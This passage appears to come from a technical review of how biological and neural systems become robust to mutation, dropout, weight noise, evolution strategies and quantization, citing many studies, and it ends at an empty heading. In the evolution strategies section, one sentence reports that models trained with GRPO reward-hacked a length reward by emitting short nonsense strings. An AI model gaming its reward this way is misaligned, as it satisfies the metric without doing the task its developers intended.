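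These molecules also became robust to mutation. In one example, a molecule spends 52% of its time in its main shape, and changing a particular letter gives it a different main shape. If a different mutation first raises the main shape's share to 88%, the same letter change leaves the main shape intact. When two shapes are nearly equal in energy, either heat or a mutation can switch the molecule from one to the other, and widening the energy gap protects against both. Molecules that already folded into an alternative shape some of the time were 2 to 14 times more likely than others to be one mutation away from having it as their main shape. This was true for all but one of the alternative shapes in the main test.

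The populations lost the ability to evolve because of this robustness. As mutations stopped producing new shapes, evolution halted much further from the target than in populations where only the most stable shape counted.

Whether robustness to noise brings robustness to mutation depends on how the system is built. It does in RNA, because the same weakness makes a molecule vulnerable to both heat and mutation, but not in the two-weight example, because the input noise affected fragile and robust pairs of weights equally.

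### Where modularity comes from

Wentworth hoped that tolerance of parameter changes would lead to modular systems. Most of the explanations that biologists have tested start somewhere else.

One of these is changing goals. In 2005, Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that networks become modular if their task keeps changing but each new task combines the same sub-problems. A network with a separate part for each sub-problem can adapt by changing a few connections between the parts. In *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (2009), Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues reproduced the effect in a model simple enough to solve mathematically and identified a possible reason why such changing goals also speed up evolution.

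Modularity does not always increase. In the simulations of *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks*, the target pattern alternated as hosts and parasites evolved against each other, and modularity did not increase under any combination of parameters, even when only half of the genes mattered for the contest. An earlier model that selected for two partly overlapping patterns had produced modular networks, but it differed in several ways, including whether the targets applied at the same time or in turn.

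A penalty on connections is another explanation for modularity. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved networks with and without this penalty. According to *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, each network had to recognise objects on the left and right sides of an eight-pixel retina and then combine the two answers. Selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks. Networks evolved with the penalty were more modular and adapted to new environments faster. The task needs few connections between the two sides, so penalising them makes sense here.

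In *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013) examined how the type of mutation affects whether networks become sparse or modular. If mutations add random numbers to the interaction strengths, as in many simulations, networks rarely become modular or even sparse. If mutations multiply the strengths by random numbers, networks become sparse, and they also become modular when the task divides into parts. For example, if an interaction the task doesn't need has drifted down to a strength of 0.01, a typical additive mutation of 0.1 would bring it back, while a mutation that changed it by 10% would move it by only 0.001. Unneeded interactions therefore tend to stay near zero when mutations are multiplicative.

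Parameter perturbation does produce structure here, but tolerance of the perturbation doesn't seem to be the reason. In the example with one and four links, proportional errors made it safer to spread the signal over more links, which makes a network less sparse. The networks become sparse because of where repeated mutations leave the weights, so a simulation that measured only robustness could miss the cause.

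There is a stronger case that robustness to noise produces modules. Ancel and Fontana compared RNA molecules that had the same main shape but different histories. Those selected to hold their shape despite heat were extremely modular, meaning that each part kept its structure when the surrounding sequence or the temperature changed, while randomly sampled molecules were not modular at all. In gene networks, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* found that disturbing the starting pattern increased the modularity that came from selecting for two activity patterns. A harmful connection between modules may show its effect only in some states, and disturbances put the network in more states. But the disturbances added to modularity that selection was already producing, and they changed the network's state, not its parameters.

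### The paradox of robustness

Frank (2023), in *Robustness and complexity*, argues that robustness may make a system's parts worse and its design more complicated. If a system corrects the failures of its parts, natural selection acts less strongly to keep those parts reliable. The parts then decay, and the system comes to depend on the correction. He calls this the paradox of robustness.

One of his examples is protection against cancer. Suppose an animal has two independent protections, each of which fails 1% of the time, and it dies young only if all its protections fail. Its risk of dying young is 1 in 10,000, and a mutation that doubles the failure rate of one protection adds another 1 in 10,000. If the animal has a third independent protection with the same failure rate, the mutation adds only 1 in a million. In a population of 100,000, selection can act on the first difference, but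 random drift would mostly outweigh selection on the second, so such mutations can spread.

Suppose all three protections decay until each fails 2% of the time. The risk is now 8 in a million, still much lower than at the start. But if the animal lost the third protection, the risk would be 4 in 10,000, four times what it was before that protection existed. Evolution can no longer easily remove the third protection, even though the animal once managed without it.

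Frank links this to constructive neutral evolution, an older theory of how complexity can build up without being useful. Some organisms edit their RNA, changing the letter C to U at certain positions. The DNA letters G and A then give the same result there, so either can spread by chance. Once many positions carry G, the letter that needs editing, losing the editing machinery would damage many proteins, so the machinery has become essential even though the organism may have gained nothing from it. Frank suggests that repeated rounds of protection and decay could explain why far more factors control a typical gene than an engineer would choose.

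If Frank is right, the structure of a robust system may reveal less about its function than one would hope, because some parts exist only to compensate for decay that other parts allowed. His argument also complicates the search for modules, since each added layer of protection makes the layers below depend on it. The logic is convincing, but there is little evidence that this process matters much in evolution. Frank concedes that compelling biological examples are hard to find, because they require tracing both the origin of the protection and the later decay. The best example he found is from engineering, where computer designers once paid for very reliable hard drives and now often spread partly redundant copies of the data over many cheap drives that fail more often.

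## Dropout: training with units removed at random

Dropout switches off randomly chosen units at each step of a neural network's training. Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues introduced it in 2012 to reduce overfitting, in which a network learns accidental patterns in its training examples and then does worse on new ones. Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues (2014), in *Dropout*, describe the method in full. For each training example, it works as follows:

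1. Keep each unit with probability p and remove the others, along with all their connections. For hidden units, those between the input and the output, p is typically 0.5.
2. Run the example through the smaller network that remains, and work out which weight changes would reduce its loss.
3. Put the removed units back and draw a new random set for the next example.

After training, all the units stay on. Each unit then receives signals from more of the other units than it did in training, so dropout multiplies the outgoing weights by p to keep the average signal the same.

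Each removal changes the network's parameters drastically, but only for one example. Training favors a low average loss over the random removals, so a network can fail badly under a few rare removals and still have a low average loss.

Randomly varying each unit's activity can work as well as removing units. Srivastava and colleagues tried multiplying each unit's activity by a random number drawn from a bell curve with mean 1. This worked about as well as dropout on small photographs and slightly better on handwritten digits, with 0.95% of test images misclassified, compared with 1.08% for dropout.

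### Random partners

The idea for dropout came partly from biology. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2010 theory of sexual reproduction by Livnat and colleagues. Sex breaks up sets of genes that work well together, so a gene rarely keeps the same partners for long. According to the theory, selection in a sexual population therefore favours genes that work well with many different partners. *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution* calls these genes "mixable" and credits the theory with motivating a key advance in deep learning. Srivastava and colleagues expected dropout to have a similar effect on units, because a unit that is useful only when certain others correct its mistakes will often have to work without them.

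The analogy is loose, as a comparison of the two processes with mutation shows.

| | Sexual reproduction | Mutation | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changes | Offspring combine half the genes of each parent | A gene changes or stops working | Units disappear and nothing replaces them |
| How often | Once per generation | Usually rarely | For every training example |
| Does the change last? | Yes, offspring can pass on their genes | Yes | No, only the weight changes made in the meantime last |

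Offspring have a complete set of genes in a new combination, while a network under dropout is missing some of its units. Dropout is therefore more like temporarily deleting a random half of the genes, seeing what goes wrong, and restoring them. Dropout also has no population of competing networks. Srivastava and colleagues describe it as training a collection of 2ⁿ smaller networks, where n is the number of units, but these all share one set of weights, and training never samples most of them.

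These differences make dropout a stronger pressure toward robustness than mutation. In an evolving population, tolerating mutations gives an advantage not much larger than the mutation rate. Dropout disrupts the network on every example, and the loss includes the resulting damage, so each training step can reduce that damage.

### Why copies help

For a simple output, we can calculate exactly what dropout rewards. Suppose that an output is the sum of contributions from n units, and that unit i contributes cᵢ. Instead of shrinking the weights after training, we can equivalently scale up the units that remain during training. Dropout then multiplies each contribution by a random number that is 1/p with probability p and 0 otherwise. This number has mean 1 and variance (1 − p)/p. Since the removals are independent, their variances add up, and for a target t

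expected squared error = (t − Σᵢcᵢ)² + ((1 − p)/p) × Σᵢcᵢ²

The first term depends only on the total, while the second, dropout's penalty, depends on how the units divide that total. The penalty is larger when one unit has a large share than when several units split that share, because each unit adds to the penalty in proportion to the square of its share.

Now suppose the n units are identical and together produce an output of 1. Each contributes 1/n, so the squares of the contributions sum to n × 1/n² = 1/n. At a drop rate of one half, (1 − p)/p is 1, so the variance of the output is also 1/n. Going from one unit to 100 reduces the variance from 1 to 0.01 and the typical error from 1 to 0.1. A network can therefore become robust to dropout by copying a feature it already has. As in the simulated gene networks, spreading a signal over several parts protects it against deletion.

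The penalty also shifts the best output away from the target, as weight noise did in the two-weight example. With n units and a drop rate of one half, the expected error is lowest when the output is n/(n + 1), which is 0.5 for one unit and 0.99 for 100.

Srivastava and colleagues called copying a poor solution and compared it to sending a message repeatedly over a noisy line. Repetition works, but a more efficient code can protect more information with the same number of symbols. Copies likewise take up units that could detect something else. Whether a network can do better than copying depends on which other arrangements are available.

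### A theorem about two-layer networks

Mianjy, Arora and Vidal (2018), in *On the Implicit Bias of Dropout*, answer this for linear networks with one hidden layer. They assume that the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal average squares. For hidden unit i, let vᵢ be the list of its incoming weights and uᵢ the list of its outgoing weights. The unit's importance is the length of one list times the length of the other, ‖uᵢ‖‖vᵢ‖, and the penalty becomes

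((1 − p)/p) × Σᵢ ‖uᵢ‖²‖vᵢ‖²

They prove that all the hidden units have the same importance whenever the average loss under dropout is as low as possible. The proof has two main steps. First, if the sum of the importances is fixed, the sum of their squares is smallest when they are equal. Second, some setting of the weights computes any given function within the network's reach with equal importances and the smallest possible sum. If a network's importances are unequal, its average loss under dropout can therefore always be lowered.

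This is a necessity theorem, and the structure it forces is equal importance. It assumes only that the average loss is as low as possible, whereas the theorems about adaptation assume that the function survives exactly. The forced structure is modest, since it rearranges the weights without adding a component. Training might stop short of the optimum, but Mianjy and colleagues rule out some ways of getting stuck for networks that reproduce their input and use the same weights in both layers. In these networks, every local minimum has equal importances, however low the drop rate. In experiments on two-layer networks with 80 inputs, 120 outputs and 20 or 80 hidden units, the importances became equal quickly, and faster at higher drop rates.

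The theorem doesn't cover how a unit's importance should be divided between its incoming and outgoing weights. Multiplying the incoming weights by 10 and dividing the outgoing ones by 10 leaves the unit's contribution to the output unchanged, so dropout has the same effect on the pairs (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) in the two-weight example, although noise added to the individual weights affects them differently.

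Dropout also affects the number of independent signals that pass through the network. Suppose a network should multiply one input by 3 and a second input by 1, and send each result to its own output. The table shows what the best network does at a drop rate of one half, according to Mianjy and colleagues' formula.

| Hidden units | Multiplier for the first input (target 3) | Multiplier for the second input (target 1) |
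|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.00 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 2.33 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 2.82 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 2.96 | 0.96 |

Dropout reduces both multipliers by the same amount, and a signal disappears if its multiplier is no larger than that amount. Dropout therefore favours low-rank networks, which carry fewer independent signals. With two hidden units, both units end up carrying the stronger signal and the weaker one is lost. With 100 units, the effect almost vanishes because there are enough units to preserve both signals.

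In these linear networks, copying can be as good as any other arrangement. If ten equally strong signals share 100 hidden units, giving each signal ten identical units achieves the smallest possible penalty. Many mixed arrangements do equally well, so the theorem does not require copies.

When the units don't divide evenly between the signals, the best arrangement under dropout can be one where the units cancel each other's errors rather than work separately, the opposite of what Srivastava and colleagues expected. In the same task with two hidden units and a drop rate of 10%, the best multipliers are 2.8 and 0.8. If each unit handled one signal, their importances would be 2.8 and 0.8, and the squares would sum to 8.48. If each unit carries half of both signals, both importances are 1.8 and the squares sum to only 6.48. But each unit in the second arrangement also sends some of each input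 to the wrong output, and these errors cancel only when both units are present.

### What dropout does to trained networks

The theorem covers linear networks, but the networks people use are nonlinear. Srivastava and colleagues trained two networks with 256 hidden units to reproduce images of handwritten digits, one with dropout and one without. The networks had similar test errors, but individual units seemed to detect edges, strokes and spots in the network trained with dropout, and nothing meaningful in the other. The average activity of the units was also lower with dropout, at about 0.7 compared with 2.0. Srivastava and colleagues conclude that dropout breaks up the dependence between units. Pictures of the features suggest this, but the researchers judged them by eye, and a unit with a recognisable feature may still depend on others.

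Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured a kind of modularity in trained networks. They used an algorithm to divide each network's units into 12 clusters, aiming for strong connections within clusters and weak ones between them. Their score, divided by 12, is roughly the average share of a cluster's connection weight that leads to other clusters, so a lower score means a more clusterable network. They compared each network with 50 copies whose weights they had randomly shuffled within each layer. The copies contain the same weights, so if the trained network scores lower than all 50, its clusters must come from how training arranged the weights.

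For each network type, five networks were trained with dropout and five without. Training then continued while 90% of the weights were pruned (deleted). The table gives some of the results after pruning.

| Network and images | Dropout | Weight leaving a cluster, trained | Weight leaving a cluster, shuffled | Networks that beat all 50 shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, digits | No | 74% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
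| Fully connected, digits | Yes | 70% | 77% | 5 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | No | 87% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
| Small convolutional, digits | Yes | 86% | 84% | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, photographs | No | 68% | 30% | 0 of 5 |
| Larger convolutional, photographs | Yes | 53% | 66% | 5 of 5 |

(A convolutional network applies the same small filters at every position in an image. The odd 30% may come from lopsided divisions. Filan and colleagues found very low scores in some other networks where small groups of units were almost cut off from the rest.)

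Dropout made the fully connected networks more clusterable, even before pruning, though by less than one percentage point. In the small convolutional networks, the trained arrangement was no more clusterable than a random one, with or without dropout. In the larger convolutional networks, dropout had a big effect after pruning, but before pruning it made the networks less clusterable, with 74% of the weight leaving a cluster compared with 68% without dropout. So dropout sometimes makes networks more clusterable, depending on the type of network and what else happens in training.

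It is also unclear why dropout should have this effect. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work, notes that one might expect dropout to reduce clustering, since it encourages each unit to draw on many others in case some disappear. In the fully connected networks, dropout increased clustering instead. Filan and colleagues also trained networks on 3,000 random images with random labels, which a network can only memorise. Without dropout, all ten networks memorised the labels and were more clustered than their shuffled versions. With dropout, accuracy on these images averaged only 21%, and six of ten networks were more clustered than their shuffled versions. Clusters therefore seem to develop as a network learns, and dropout doesn't add to them when it prevents learning.

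The task also affects how modular a network becomes. Filan and colleagues trained networks to add two digits placed side by side, a task that lends itself to processing each half separately. After pruning, 71% of the connection weight from a cluster went to units outside it, compared with 77% in shuffled copies of the networks. When the two digits were always the same and the network only had to name them, the gap was one percentage point. This fits the evidence from simulated gene networks that modularity often comes from the structure of the task.

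Even the most clusterable fully connected networks in the table are far from modular in Wentworth's sense, because about 70% of a typical cluster's connection weight is on connections to units outside it. The scores also measure only where the weights are, not whether the clusters perform separate functions or help a network keep working when it loses units.

### Copies of facts, and the decline of dropout

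Liu, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *Drop Dropout on Single-Epoch Language Model Pretraining*, found indirect evidence that dropout produces copies in language models. They trained versions of BERT, a model that fills in missing words, with and without dropout, and then tried to change individual facts stored in the models. One editing method succeeded more often on models trained without dropout. Liu and colleagues suggest that dropout leads a model to store several independent copies of a fact, so an edit may miss some of them. We would expect such copies from the penalty, but they didn't look for them directly, and a second editing method worked equally well on both kinds of model.

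The main finding was that dropout made language models worse. Besides BERT, the researchers trained two sizes of Pythia, a model that predicts the next word, with 160 million and 1.4 billion parameters. The models trained without dropout had lower loss and did better on tests of grammar and question answering, and marginally better on inference. Models trained with dropout for only the first 35% of training also did worse than those trained without it.

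The likely reason is that large language models hardly overfit. According to *No Train No Gain* (2023), so much text is available that developers typically train even the largest models on each piece no more than once. A model trained only once on an example has little opportunity to memorise it, so dropout disrupts training without solving a problem. Srivastava and colleagues had already found that dropout helped less once a dataset was large enough.

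Developers have reduced the drop rate over time. Liu and colleagues trace it from 0.5 in 2012 to 0.3 in the original transformer, the design behind today's language models, and to 0.1 in BERT, GPT-2 and T5. The developers of LLaMA, an open model from 2023, don't report using any dropout, and Liu and colleagues describe large language models in general as trained without it. Its role in the newest models is less certain, because Liu and colleagues' own experiments stop at 1.4 billion parameters and developers may use dropout without reporting it. Dropout is still useful when a model is trained on the same data repeatedly. Liu and colleagues used it when they fine-tuned their models on small datasets, and it could return to the main stage of training if developers run short of new text.

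### Self-repair without dropout

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that a large language model partly compensated when they removed one of its parts, even though it had been trained without dropout of any kind. They tested the 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that each called for a fact, such as which sport a certain athlete played.

The model gives every possible next word (or piece of a word) a score, called a logit. It has 32 pairs of layers. In each pair, an attention layer brings in information from earlier words, and an MLP layer then processes the result at each position separately. Every layer adds its output to a running total from which the model computes the scores, so one can measure how much each layer directly adds to the score of the highest-scoring word. McGrath and colleagues removed one layer at a time by replacing its output with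 the output it produced on other prompts, then measured how the later layers' contributions changed.

"The Hydra Effect: Emergent Self-repair in Language Model Computations" reports two kinds of compensation. After an attention layer was removed, a later attention layer often contributed more than before. The paper calls this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads. Some late MLP layers, which normally lower the score of the favoured word, also lowered it less after the removal. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost score.

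That figure probably overstates how much the model repairs itself. Suppose an attention layer adds 10 to a word's score and later MLP layers always subtract 70% of whatever it adds. Without the attention layer, the MLP layers no longer subtract 7, so the score falls by 3 instead of 10. This looks like 70% repair, but no backup has taken over. McGrath and colleagues call this pattern erasure and distinguish it from self-repair. When they removed the attention layer in the 23rd pair, almost all the compensation was erasure. After removals in earlier layers, other attention layers did more of the compensating, which is better evidence of a backup.

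The compensation is also incomplete, whereas the adaptation theorems describe an exact return to a set point. Still, it shows that a network can acquire some tolerance to losing parts even if none were removed during training.

Earlier researchers had seen similar "backup heads" in GPT-2 Small and suspected that dropout had produced them, which was plausible because GPT-2's training used dropout. McGrath and colleagues say their result disproves this explanation. It does show that self-repair doesn't require dropout, but dropout could still have strengthened the backups in GPT-2. Testing this would require comparing models that differ only in whether their training used dropout.

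It is unclear why a model would devote parameters to surviving damage that never occurs in normal use. McGrath and colleagues suggest that gradient descent itself may occasionally break a component during training, so that a network with backups does better. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is a conjecture. They also mention an alternative explanation, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has units by letting the features overlap. Research on self-repair has continued in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) and *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026). Researchers could test the conjecture by recording which components stop working during training and checking whether backups develop mainly for those.

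## Weight noise and evolution strategies

Weight noise is the training method that most resembles mutation. Dropout removes whole units, but weight noise changes every weight a little and leaves the network complete. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a new random number for every weight, usually from a bell curve with mean zero, and add it to the weight.
2. Run some training examples through the noisy network and work out which weight changes would reduce its loss.
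3. Take the noise away again and make those changes to the original weights.

Like dropout, weight noise disturbs the network for only one step, but training can directly reduce the damage it causes. In 1994, Alan Murray and Peter Edwards predicted that weight noise during training would make networks more tolerant of faults, and their simulations of two classification tasks supported this. They had analog circuits in mind, where weights are never exact.

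Noise also limits how much information a weight can store. If a weight's useful values span a range of about 1 and the noise is about 0.1, the weight can hold roughly ten distinguishable values, or 3.3 bits. With noise of 0.01, it can hold about a hundred, or 6.6 bits. In 1993, Geoffrey Hinton and Drew van Camp used this limit in a training method that adjusts the noise during training. The method balances the error the noise causes against the reduction in stored information, so only the weights that need precision are kept precise. If the noise is fixed, a network that needs more precision has to get it some other way.

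### Escape by larger weights

One way to reduce the effect of weight noise is to make the weights larger. If noise of size 0.1 affects a but not b in the earlier two-weight network, whose output is a·b·x, the typical output error at (a, b) = (1, 1) and x = 1 is 0.1. At (10, 0.1), which computes the same function, it is 0.01, because the error in a is multiplied by b. Training could keep increasing a and decreasing b indefinitely. This doesn't work when noise affects both weights, because a large a multiplies any error in b.

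Many networks have normalisation layers, which rescale signals to a standard size, and this lets them resist weight noise by enlarging their weights. If such a layer follows a set of weights, multiplying those weights by ten doesn't change the output, but it makes noise of a fixed size about a tenth as harmful. The network then becomes more robust by the usual test, although its organisation hasn't changed.

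Making the weights larger doesn't help if the noise is proportional to each weight, because the noise grows with them. It also doesn't help if the noise is proportional to the largest weight in a layer, which is a plausible model for hardware that has to fit all of a layer's weights into a limited range. Under this second model, one very large weight exposes all the others to more noise, so training should favour weights of similar size. What training favours therefore depends on the noise model, and a claim that a network tolerates noise of size 0.1 means little without the size of its weights.

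### Analog chips

Weights vary in practice on analog chips. These chips can store weights as electrical conductances and multiply signals in the same place, which saves the energy of moving data. But the conductances can take only a limited number of values, and the calculations are noisy.

Engineers can respond by training with simulated noise. In *ABNAT*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) combine this with attention distillation, which trains a model to reproduce another model's attention patterns. These patterns determine how much each word draws on the others. The researchers compare the patterns in a noise-free model with those in noisy models trained with and without their method. They seem to be trying to preserve an existing internal pattern under noise, not to find out whether noise creates a new one.

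Li, Wu and Chen (2026), in *Robust Parameter-Efficient LLM Adaptation on Analog Hardware*, keep a language model's pretrained weights fixed on the chip and train a small set of added weights both to perform a new task and to compensate for hardware errors. They also reshaped the inputs to reduce errors, which improved fine-tuning under noise for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. Because the added weights are trained in advance, they, unlike an integrator, would not respond if the chip's errors later changed.

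Tolerance to weight noise also depends on how a model generates text. An ordinary language model writes one word at a time and can't revise it, so an error caused by noise can affect everything that follows. A diffusion language model starts with a masked sequence and fills it in over several rounds. In *Beyond Autoregression*, Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026) found, partly from measurements on a cluster of 16 analog chips, that diffusion models tolerated 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise. Their tests supported the idea that these models benefit from committing to each word later, when more of the context is settled, and ruled out the explanation that the noise averages out over the rounds. The tolerance therefore comes from a design that engineers chose, rather than one that noise produced.

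### A cloud of perturbed copies

Evolution strategies (ES) train a network with weight noise and no gradients. The name covers many algorithms, but the version that researchers use for large networks repeats three steps:

1. Make N copies of the network and add independent noise of size σ to all the weights of each copy.
2. Score every copy on the task.
3. Move the original network towards the noise of the copies that scored above average and away from the noise of those that scored below.

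For language models, the movement is

change in weights = (α/N) × Σᵢ Zᵢεᵢ

where εᵢ is copy i's noise before scaling by σ, Zᵢ is its score measured in standard deviations from the mean, and α sets the step size. The copies then disappear, and only the centre of the cloud carries over to the next round.

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017) point out in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* that ES maximises the average score of the whole cloud, not the score at its centre. They show the difference on a two-parameter landscape, a hill with a small hole at the top where the score drops to zero. With σ = 0.16, the centre of the cloud settles in the hole because most of the copies land on the high ground around it. With σ = 0.002, the cloud stays on the edge of the hole, much as ordinary gradient ascent does. On a ridge that narrows as it rises, a wide cloud stops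 partway because too many copies would fall off further along.

Lehman and colleagues then tested networks of about 167,000 weights that make a simulated humanoid walk. They trained ten networks to a score of about 6,000 with each of three methods: ES with σ = 0.02; TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients and adds no noise to the weights; and a genetic algorithm, which mutates networks and keeps the best 5% in each generation. They made 1,000 perturbed versions of each trained network and divided their median score by the original network's score. At noise of 0.02, the ES networks kept significantly more of their score than the others.

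But the networks from the genetic algorithm were less robust than those from TRPO, which trains by gradients, even when Lehman and colleagues tested the genetic algorithm's networks with the smaller mutations used to train them, about a ninth the size. This may be because van Nimwegen and colleagues' theory describes populations that have settled on a neutral set, whereas these populations had spent their 1,000 generations improving. Larger mutations might have favoured robustness more strongly, but they destabilised the genetic algorithm because they too rarely preserved performance.

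Lehman and colleagues measured only scores, so the ES networks might have been organised differently or just had larger weights. Researchers also disagree about whether ES is special. *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020) argues that ES and finite differences, a standard way to estimate a gradient from small changes in the parameters, become the same as the number of parameters grows. The disagreement seems to be mostly about labels, because finite differences with equally large perturbations would also be sensitive to curvature. Large perturbations should favour robustness with either method, and a perturbation can be large even when σ looks small. With 167,000 weights and σ = 0.02, the typical copy is 8.2 units from the centre.

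### The claimed equivalence with gradient descent

Kucharavy, Guerraoui and Dolamic (2023), in *Evolutionary Algorithms in the Light of SGD*, prove that stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each step from a small random batch of examples, is equivalent to a simple class of evolutionary algorithms. Results about one could therefore be applied to the other. Algorithms in this class change the weights at random, score each mutant separately, and keep the best. The class includes the genetic algorithm in the humanoid test but not ES, because ES combines information from many copies.

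The proof relies on a smooth surface looking like a tilted plane up close. On a plane, the best step of a given length goes straight up the slope, which is the gradient step. With enough random mutants, one will land close to this step. The equivalence therefore holds in the limit as the number of mutants goes to infinity and the step size goes to zero.

That limit also removes any preference for flatness that the mutations create. Halving the size of a mutation halves the effect of the slope but quarters the effect of the curvature, so for tiny mutations only the slope matters. The theorem does not establish whether larger mutations favour robust networks.

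In practice, the number of mutants is always small. Kucharavy and colleagues calculate that in more than about 100 dimensions, a random mutant has no realistic chance of pointing within 30 degrees of the gradient, but they argue that large networks have many other useful directions. They trained a network with 9,854 parameters to recognise handwritten digits using only 20 mutants per step, and it reached over 60% accuracy after 800 steps. This shows that the method can learn, but it is weak evidence of equivalence, because the networks in the dropout experiments classified about 99% of digits correctly.

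Kucharavy and colleagues also suggest that flat minima reflect redundant features, by analogy with organisms that tolerate mutations. They compared a wide network trained with dropout and small batches to two networks trained with large batches and no dropout. The first had a flatter minimum and was more robust to corrupted images and features, but was no better at recognising digits it hadn't seen in training. Redundancy would explain this robustness, but the researchers inferred the redundancy from the robustness itself, and dropout may have caused both the redundancy and the flatness.

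### Evolution strategies for language models

Earlier work with ES used 10,000 or more copies for networks with at most a few million parameters. *Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu, Gan and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned all the weights of language models with up to 8 billion parameters using 30 copies. One task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals a target. The table compares ES with the best result from two standard reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO.

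| Model | Accuracy before tuning | Best with reinforcement learning | ES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 0.1% | 0.5% | 14.4% |
| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 31.2% | 55.1% | 66.8% |
| LLaMA-3.2, 1 billion | 0.4% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion | 8.1% | 51.3% | 61.2% |

When Qiu and colleagues rewarded short answers, some models trained with GRPO produced short strings of nonsense symbols, while those trained with ES did not. They suggest that ES avoids such reward hacks because a small change to the weights usually breaks them, which lowers the average score of the perturbed models. They also expect ES-trained models to tolerate weight noise well, based on Lehman and colleagues' result, but they did not measure this.

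In the available measurements, the model became more sensitive to weight noise as training went on. Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model on small Sudoku puzzles for 500 steps and tested it with different amounts of noise during training. Noise hardly changed the model's average score at the start, but consistently lowered it after 100 steps and lowered it even more after 500. For most of the training, all 30 noisy copies scored worse than the unperturbed model, yet the unperturbed model kept improving.

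This is possible because ES uses only the differences between the copies' scores. If the original solves 80% of the puzzles and the copies solve between 60% and 70%, the copies that solve 70% still indicate better directions than those that solve 60%. With σ = 0.001 and α = 0.0005, each copy is about 84 units from the original, but averaging cancels most of the noise and the step is only about 7.6 units long. If damage grows with the square of the distance, the step does about 1/120 as much damage as the noise in a typical copy.

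The same subtraction of the average weakens the pressure towards flatness. Damage that all the copies share cancels out, so it can't move the centre. ES moves towards the flatter side of the cloud only if noise does less damage there than on the other side.

These results show that a network can become more fragile while its training adds noise to every weight at every step. They don't contradict the humanoid experiment, which compared different methods at the same score. Dailey and colleagues followed one method as its score rose, and a model that can barely solve Sudoku has little performance to lose when noise is added.

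### Longer pretraining and greater sensitivity

Ordinary gradient training can have a similar effect. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained small language models (15 to 90 million parameters) on 4 to 128 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), then added noise to the weights. The longer a model had trained, the more the same amount of noise damaged its predictions. With enough noise, further training eventually made the noisy models worse, even though the noise-free models kept improving.

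They explain this with a linear network that has two layers of weights and learns the strongest features of its task first. Let d be the number of units in each layer and s² the variance of the noise. Learning a feature of strength f lowers the loss without noise by f², but the larger weights also amplify errors, which adds 2ds²f to the expected loss. If d = 100 and s = 0.05, this increase is 0.5f. A feature of strength 2 is then worth learning, since it removes 4 from the loss and adds 1, but a feature of strength 0.3 is not, since it removes 0.09 and adds 0.15. A network trained without noise learns the weaker feature anyway and becomes more fragile.

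Training with the same noise would avoid this. As with dropout, it would reduce every feature's strength by the same amount, here 0.25, and the network would become robust by leaving out features weaker than that.

Sensitivity matters in practice because fine-tuning also changes the weights. OLMo-1B, an open model with 1 billion parameters, did up to 3% worse on a test of following instructions when it was trained on 3 trillion tokens before fine-tuning instead of 2.3 trillion. Springer and colleagues did not see this decline in 7-billion-parameter models trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, so it may appear later in larger models or not at all. They set the size of the noise by the spread of the weights before training. If the weights grew during training, the noise became smaller relative to them but still did more damage, so larger weights did not protect these models.

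### Changes in the weights and internal structure

None of these studies compared how networks trained with and without noise compute their answers. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (Hoy, Wang and Pan, 2026) came closest for ES, by comparing the weight changes that ES and GRPO made to the same 4-billion-parameter model. The model learned four tasks in turn and reached similar accuracy with both methods.

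| After four tasks | ES | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Total distance the weights moved | 173 | 1.84 |
| Share of weights that hardly changed | 2.1% | 87.7% |
| Stable rank (roughly, the number of independent directions in a layer's change) | 1,078 | 103 |

Nearly all of the movement under ES was random, so these numbers don't show that ES reorganised the whole network. If every ES step were pure noise, the distance after T steps would be about α√(Td/N), where d is now the number of weights in the model. With α = 0.00075, 30 copies and 4 billion weights, this formula gives 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, the same distances that Hoy and colleagues measured. Accuracy also stayed high along the straight line between the ES and GRPO solutions, so most of the difference between them lies in directions that barely affect the tasks.

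This resembles neutral drift in a small population, which wanders through equally fit genotypes without gathering at the most robust ones. The weights change a great deal, but we can learn little from the change about how the network works. The drift also does some harm. Over the four tasks, accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with ES and rose to 78.3% with GRPO, although ES did better on a test of following instructions. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, likewise found that ES made smaller models forget more than GRPO did, which they attribute to ES's larger and less selective weight changes.

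## Quantization: surviving rounded weights

Quantization rounds a network's weights to a few allowed values, so that each weight takes less memory and a chip can read it faster. Like weight noise, it shifts almost every weight a little. But noise differs from one draw to the next, while rounding a given weight to a given set of values always produces the same error. A network might therefore learn to tolerate that error and remain sensitive to other errors.

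### Rounding to a grid

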